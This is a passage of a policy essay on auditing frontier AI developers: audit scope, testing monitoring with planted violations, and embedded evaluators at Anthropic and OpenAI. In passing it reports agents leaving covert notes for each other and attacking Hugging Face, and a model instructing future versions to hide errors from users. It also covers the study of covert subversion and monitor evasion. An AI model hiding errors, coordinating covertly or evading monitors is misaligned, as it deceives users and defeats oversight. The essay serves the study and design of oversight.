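An audit team can cover models, systems or governance. Audits of models, such as tests of whether safeguards block dangerous answers, give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and their results go out of date fastest. Results on systems such as access controls and monitoring last longer, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills required. Audits of governance are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but a company can have good committees while its controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies for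 handling incidents, but its staff failed to fix known security flaws.

The choice between employees and an outside firm affects both secrecy and trust. Employees know the systems and can examine secrets without taking them outside the company, but outsiders may dismiss their work as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and has to be shown the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also warn against letting staff audit controls they recently helped design.

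Internal auditors need access to logs, incident records and staff to find out whether controls work in practice. With only policies and organisation charts, they can check little more than what the company intends to do. Gomez and colleagues want internal auditors to give only limited assurance where the company can't safely provide the technical evidence.

They suggest yearly audits of governance and stable systems, and half-yearly or quarterly audits of selected risks that change fast. Unexpected problems would get a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks, which may still be too slow. If OpenAI had started such a review on 26 May, it would have finished between 7 and 21 July, possibly after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. Reviewers could have raised the alarm before they finished, but only if they had already understood what they were seeing.

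The IIA requires internal audit plans to be "dynamic and updated timely" when a company's risks, systems or operations change. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates, for example every quarter, the minimum for a frontier developer. An update requires little beyond the head of audit's time. They cite Anthropic's disclosures to show how quickly a plan can become outdated. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

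Updating the plan doesn't produce evidence by itself, though. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors spend 100 days on cyber evaluations in the first quarter, 100 on safety classifiers in the second and 80 on incident response in the third. If a classifier failed in July, the auditors might not look at it again until the following spring. Software that sent the classifier a few forbidden requests every hour could detect many such failures the same day. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing and consider it the most demanding and least mature option.

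### How fast, and who can suppress it?

The table compares the sources that could keep an audit's conclusion current.

| Source | How soon it brings news | Who can suppress it | How outside auditors can test it once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge letter | Often quarterly | The managers who sign it | Compare it with the records of changes |
| Internal audit | Same day for automatic checks, weeks for a review | Executives who control its budget and access; the board | Repeat some of its tests; compare draft reports with final ones |
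| Developer's risk report | About every six months | The authors and the executives who approve it | Trace claims to the original data; compare old estimates with later results |
| Quarterly summary for the state | Up to three months | Whoever shortens the internal assessment | Compare it with the full assessment and with what staff knew that day |
| Incident report | Within days of someone recognising the incident | Staff who close the alert; managers who decide it doesn't qualify | Reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts |
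| Staff reporting channel | Same day | Managers who intimidate staff; whoever receives the report | Send test reports; interview randomly chosen staff |

American auditing standards, as the CAQ summarises them, let outside auditors use more of internal auditors' work when the internal auditors are more competent and objective, and require outside auditors to do more of their own testing when the risk is higher. Outside auditors also have to check the quality of any work they use. A signature on a review is little evidence of its quality, because someone can sign it off without having looked for problems.

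Developers sometimes report bad news about themselves quickly. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, which disclosed the gap in its classifier, 30 days after the cutoff for its evidence. But readers can't see what a report leaves out, and a company may be too optimistic without hiding anything. Financial auditors check for excessive optimism by comparing last year's important estimates with what happened later. If an AI developer's risk estimates were unbiased and their errors independent, the chance that its last five would all be too low is 1 in 32.

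Illinois will require quarterly risk summaries, but these go to the state, so a customer who relies on the last audit may never see them. The auditors can ask for the summaries and should check, for example, whether staff already knew about any problem that became public in May when they wrote the March summary.

An incident report can arrive long after the incident even when the company meets the deadline. If the intrusions by Anthropic's models had fallen under a 72-hour deadline that started at discovery, the report would have been due on 27 July 2026, about three months after the first intrusion. The Illinois attorney general must give legislators an overview of incident reports by January 2029, but it will be anonymized, so readers can't use it to judge whether a particular company's audit is still valid.

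To test incident reporting, auditors could reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts that staff closed as harmless. Suppose staff closed 5,000 alerts in a year, and auditors find that 3 of the 100 they sampled were real incidents. The best estimate is 150 missed incidents, but the sample is compatible with anything from about 30 to 430.

Employees may be the only people able to report that a manager has hidden a finding. Mondaq notes that Illinois companies should create an anonymous internal channel and that staff can call a state hotline. If five people know of a problem and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. If fear of exposure halves each person's chance, that falls to 41 per cent. It may fall further if everyone assumes that a colleague has already reported the problem.

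If nobody uses a reporting channel, there may be nothing to report, or people may not trust it. With the board's permission, auditors can send a few invented concerns through it and see who responds, how soon, and whether anyone tries to identify the sender. They should also check that somebody understood the concerns. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, an employee says he showed an inspector photographs of the corrosion, and no action followed.

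### Does the developer end up checking itself?

These measures return much of the work to the developer, and outside audits were meant to avoid that. A company with something to hide could neglect its monitoring and then truthfully report that it had found no violations. Automated checks don't solve the problem, because somebody has to check the software, and Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that each check could require another, without end.

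Auditors can learn something about the months when they are away by testing the company's monitoring. With 20 spare days, they could repeat the company's capability tests, but that would add only one more result for one date. They could instead plant 20 fake violations in the agents' logs on random days, without warning the monitoring staff. If the monitoring flags 16 of them, its detection rate is about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 56 to 94 per cent.

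Suppose the monitoring then flags eight real violations in the next quarter. The auditors can estimate that about ten occurred, or perhaps as many as 14 if the true detection rate is at the bottom of that interval. If nobody had tested the monitoring, the auditors couldn't tell whether those eight were nearly all the violations or a tiny share of them.

The estimate assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, and that nobody removes any from the results before the auditors get the count. The company should therefore send the monitoring results straight to storage that neither its managers nor its agents can alter. It should also repeat the test with planted violations whenever it changes the monitoring or deploys a much more capable model, because the old detection rate may no longer apply.

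Auditors also have to follow each planted violation until someone decides how to respond. A test that counted only alerts would have recorded OpenAI's 27 June alert as a success, even though staff let the run continue.

For agents in internal deployment, testing the developer's monitoring is probably more useful than repeating the same audit tests, because the agents produce new logs every day. It is much less useful for judging a new model's capabilities, because monitoring records only what agents have already tried to do. If auditors suspect that managers are deceiving them, they should rely on their own tests, preferably unannounced.

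## What should auditors examine, and who should decide?

Auditors should examine the same core items at every frontier developer and decide for themselves how to spend the rest of their time. A public body should set the core items and choose the auditors. Neither of the two main arrangements for embedded evaluators meets these standards. At Anthropic, six METR employees have had nearly the same access as staff since October 2026, and Anthropic can't stop them from publishing. OpenAI agreed in November to let four organisations investigate specific questions. Both developers chose their own evaluators. When researchers in India stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, the auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report illegal pollution as legal.

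### Four choices about scope

Whoever plans an audit has to make at least four choices about its scope, and each has drawbacks either way.

Auditors can examine one model or the whole company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Such an evaluation addresses a clear question and costs fairly little. But the package server behind the attack on Hugging Face was not specific to any model, so testing a single model would have missed it. Auditors who examine the whole company can include shared systems, though they have less time for each system.

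Auditors can examine only released models or include unreleased ones. Unreleased models are awkward to audit because developers guard them most closely and change them often. Leaving them out would be worse, since most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Auditors can check written controls faster than they can test whether those controls work. An auditor can read an incident procedure in an afternoon, but to learn whether staff would stop a suspicious test run, someone has to stage an alert and watch what they do. In June, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue, which an auditor couldn't have predicted from a written procedure.

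Auditors can work through a list of known risks or search openly for new ones. A list keeps them from neglecting biological weapons for something that looks more interesting. But a list written in January 2026 probably wouldn't have included agents leaving each other notes on a server. An open search might have found the notes, but it has no clear stopping point, and if the auditors find nothing, readers can't tell whether they looked in the right places.

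Current reviews combine these options in different ways. According to NDTV, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR will study a single training run at OpenAI but can look for any kind of misaligned behaviour in it.

### A fixed core and time to redirect

The incidents of 2026 are an argument for doing both. Auditors should check a fixed core of items every year at every developer, whatever the risk scores, and keep some time that they can redirect without asking the company. The core might consist of these checks:

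- Is the company's list of models, agents and test environments complete, including those that contractors run?
- Are the environments that should be offline really offline?
- Does the monitoring catch planted violations, and does anyone then act?
- Who can copy the weights of the most capable models?
- What can the most capable model do, whether or not the company plans to release it?

The second check would probably have exposed the fault behind Anthropic's break-ins, and the third might have exposed OpenAI's slow response to alerts.

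In the schedule proposed earlier, the auditors would decide how to spend 40 of their 120 days, which are the reserve for triggers and the time for areas with low risk scores. They would spend most of the other 80 on the core. They need the flexible days because nobody knows at the start how long a question will take. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face planned two days at OpenAI and needed six, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

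When auditors spend less time on the same tests at each company, readers have less to compare across companies. Suppose auditors could read 299 agent logs at each company if they spent all 120 days on these tests. In 80 days, they could read 199. If they found no violations in those logs, they could conclude that the violation rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, rather than below 1 per cent with 299 logs.

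Readers cannot fairly compare developers by what auditors find in the redirected time. Suppose auditors find three serious weaknesses at one developer, two of them in the core, and five at another, one of them in the core. The second total may be higher only because the auditors chose to examine a badly run contractor. Auditors should therefore report the core findings separately and warn readers not to add them to the findings from the redirected time.

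Replacing a test that has become too easy also makes results harder to compare over time. Running the old and new tests side by side for a year would help. Companies will prepare for core questions they know in advance, so auditors should keep the questions the same but vary the machines, logs and tasks they examine.

The two-to-one split is a guess. Auditors could improve on it by recording which part of their work led to each serious finding.

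### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company is creating three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Those in the third also get access close to an employee's, and METR was the only organisation in that tier at the time of the announcement.

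Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may tell them anything they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

The last exception may matter more than it seems. In May, METR concluded that people would probably notice a plot in the models' written reasoning. It based this partly on what the companies had told it about how they built their models. If Anthropic adopted a design that let models do more of their thinking without words, METR might have to infer the change from tests.

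METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's November review, probably under an older agreement, since METR began that work in August.

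METR largely sets its own scope within these limits. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, as well as what they publish. But Anthropic decides which organisations to admit and to which tier.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its own first-tier evaluators don't have that freedom. Anthropic says new evaluators must first learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. That reason is understandable, but the arrangement gives SecureBio an incentive to soften its criticism, because Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

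### Four assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows their assignments, as described by ITPro and by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning trains a model using rewards, and checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Access and limits |
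|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR, first assignment | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run only |
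| METR, second assignment (preliminary agreement) | How well OpenAI's monitoring withstands attempts to evade it | Follows an earlier stress test |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's alignment tests after training miss, and how to improve them | Concentrates on OpenAI's own tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to fix faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

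Apollo will test the claim that training hasn't given models an incentive for subversion, meaning secret work against their developers. It will also check whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. The concern has some basis in training, where GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

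Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

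The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that monitoring of internal agents was off for a week in October. If October falls within the agreed period, Apollo can check the monitoring records for the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions, but readers might never learn that monitoring was off.

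OpenAI therefore has much more influence over scope than Anthropic does. METR has the most freedom of the four, because it sets its own priorities within the selected training run. But the choice of run limits what METR can examine. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A study of one run could miss most of them, just as the earlier investigation missed the first warnings because they fell outside its agreed dates.

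### How close is this to an employee's access?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers think the company has broken this promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

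Access to Slack matters because problems often first appear in informal messages. If the OpenAI team that saw agents messaging each other in late May discussed it on Slack, an evaluator with access could have read about it more than six weeks before the attack. An evaluator who relied on approved interviews would have had to interview someone who knew about it and ask a question that brought it up.

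OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he concluded that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo itself wants more, because it thinks a truly independent assessment requires an employee's level of access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide.

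But OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also couldn't reveal on their own that OpenAI had redacted something, whereas Apollo can discuss redactions openly.

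A contract for embedded evaluators should name a senior person they can call at any hour and say when they may go to the government instead, because evaluators who notice a problem may not have the power to stop it. Many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Observers might well have noticed the problem sooner, but OpenAI's own staff noticed it too, and an outsider who couldn't stop the test run would have had to persuade the same people.

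### Three dismissals

Evaluators need employees who are willing to talk to them, and this became harder to count on in October. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers the week before: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

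The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to mean that OpenAI was accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the researchers' letter, which says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

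The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the breach, and the researchers may not know everything its investigation found. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient, and outsiders can rarely detect this.

Whatever the reason, other employees now know that three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expects people to speak less freely as a result. The three wrote a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

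The list of approved employees makes the rules clearer, but mostly because everyone who isn't on it knows to be careful. Anthropic's staff can share far more, although they have to judge what the exceptions cover. At either company, a written promise not to punish honest mistakes made in talking to an evaluator would probably encourage people to speak.

### Who controls the report?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

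Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

The companies reasonably fear leaks, since an embedded evaluator sees secrets that rivals would pay a lot for. An evaluator may also be easier to hack than a developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

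The companies have discussed preventing leaks by having employees watch evaluators as they work, and by barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would discourage staff from speaking frankly. The ban on working at two developers seems fairer, but evaluators are already scarce, and it would limit each of them to one developer at a time. It would also rule out short exchanges between developers, like those that nuclear inspectors make to keep a fresh perspective.

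In an open letter in September, evaluators called for common standards, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. These demands are modest, and Anthropic's terms for METR nearly meet them.

An evaluator who wants to be invited back is under pressure even when the terms are generous. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. A law could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access and requiring that a regulator receive the full report. The regulator could then judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

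### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also ran the inspection experiment described earlier. The state requires highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants normally hire and pay the auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and changed the rules for one group for two years.

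In that group, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut it most.

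Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so more honest people taking over the work can't fully explain the improvement. But because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, it is hard to say how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks.

AI auditing could copy all of this except perhaps the bonus for accuracy, which requires a correct answer to compare with. If the six signatories of the White House Accord each paid for four basic audits a year at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, a central pool would need about $7 million to $14 million. A second team would need about 16 days per company to back-check a fifth of the fixed core.

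The reform might achieve less in AI, because independent pay makes auditors more willing to report what they find but no better at finding it. The auditors in Gujarat mostly knew how to measure smoke and had a reason to lie about it, whereas auditors of AI developers may be honest and still overlook a fault, as most of those in the sabotage experiment did. Back-checks would also work much better for facts, such as whether a test machine is online, than for a judgement that risk is acceptable.

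### The credit-rating problem

Critics of a market for AI auditors compare it to credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A strict agency risked losing business to a lenient one, and investors bore the losses from bad ratings years later. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given the top rating in 2006.

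The incentive could be even stronger in AI because auditors would have so few customers. If four auditors shared six developers equally, losing one client would cost an auditor two-thirds of its income. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI shows how close the two sides can get. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, The Information reported, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That may be fine for a company that helps debug models, but it would be a bad basis for an audit.

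Fathom and other supporters of licensed verifiers reply that a verifier that was lenient with its clients could lose its licence and all its business. But official recognition didn't keep the American rating agencies strict. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission designated certain agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. The threat of losing a licence works only if someone regularly checks the verifiers' work and is willing to withdraw licences. With four verifiers in the market, a regulator might hesitate to close one.

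Assigning auditors centrally would address the incentive more directly, and it could be combined with licences. In November, the experts advising California recommended that the state consider it. Auditors could still compete, with the regulator giving more work to those who detect the most planted faults. The regulator would have to be competent, and developers would have to admit auditors they didn't choose.

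The decisions could then be divided like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to the fixed core | Regulator, with advice from auditors and developers | The same core for every developer, revised each year |
| Which auditor comes | Regulator, at random among qualified auditors without conflicts of interest | The developer can object only to a specific conflict |
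| How to use the remaining time | Auditor | The auditor publishes what it examined and why |
| What the auditor may not see | The law, in narrow categories | The auditor reports every refusal |
| What to redact | Developer, within the same categories | The regulator reads the full version |

Developers would still have some influence under this system, because they know their models best and their advice would shape the core. But a developer couldn't keep a whole training run or month out of an audit by leaving it out of the contract.

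### Too few auditors

METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. The San Francisco Fed requested the same total, 12, in additional examiners for Silicon Valley Bank alone. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

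Whether he is right depends on the scope. Six people together work about 1,300 days a year, roughly eleven times the annual budget in the invented audit plan. That is plenty for the fixed core, but METR needed about 220 days to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. At that rate, the six could answer about six such questions a year, or three if they spent half their time reading. Apollo's team has about 500 working days for its four claims, which is tight but plausible.

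There are no good public figures for how many people work at frontier developers. According to Mowshowitz, Wang estimated that she and the 1,385 others who had signed a petition to slow AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of these employees. If she is right, the total is about 14,000 to 17,000. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees in early 2024. METR has grown since, and its donors' recent commitments of around $71 million would pay for at most 71 of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. OpenAI reportedly considered paying about 70 times that amount for Goodfire.

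The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix than the lack of money, because many qualified people have worked for a developer or will be offered a job by one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI. That experience is useful, and she has said she felt more comfortable criticising from outside. A strict ban on former employees would exclude some of the best candidates, so regulators would probably do better to bar people only from auditing their own recent work.

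Large consultancies could add auditing capacity. Anthropic is already working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. A regulator would have to check what else such a firm sells to AI developers before letting it audit them.

While auditors are scarce, regulators will be tempted to pay only for the fixed core of an audit, because its results are easy to compare, and to drop the time that auditors can redirect. Auditors would then check every year whether test machines are offline, but might have no time left to look for problems that nobody has listed.
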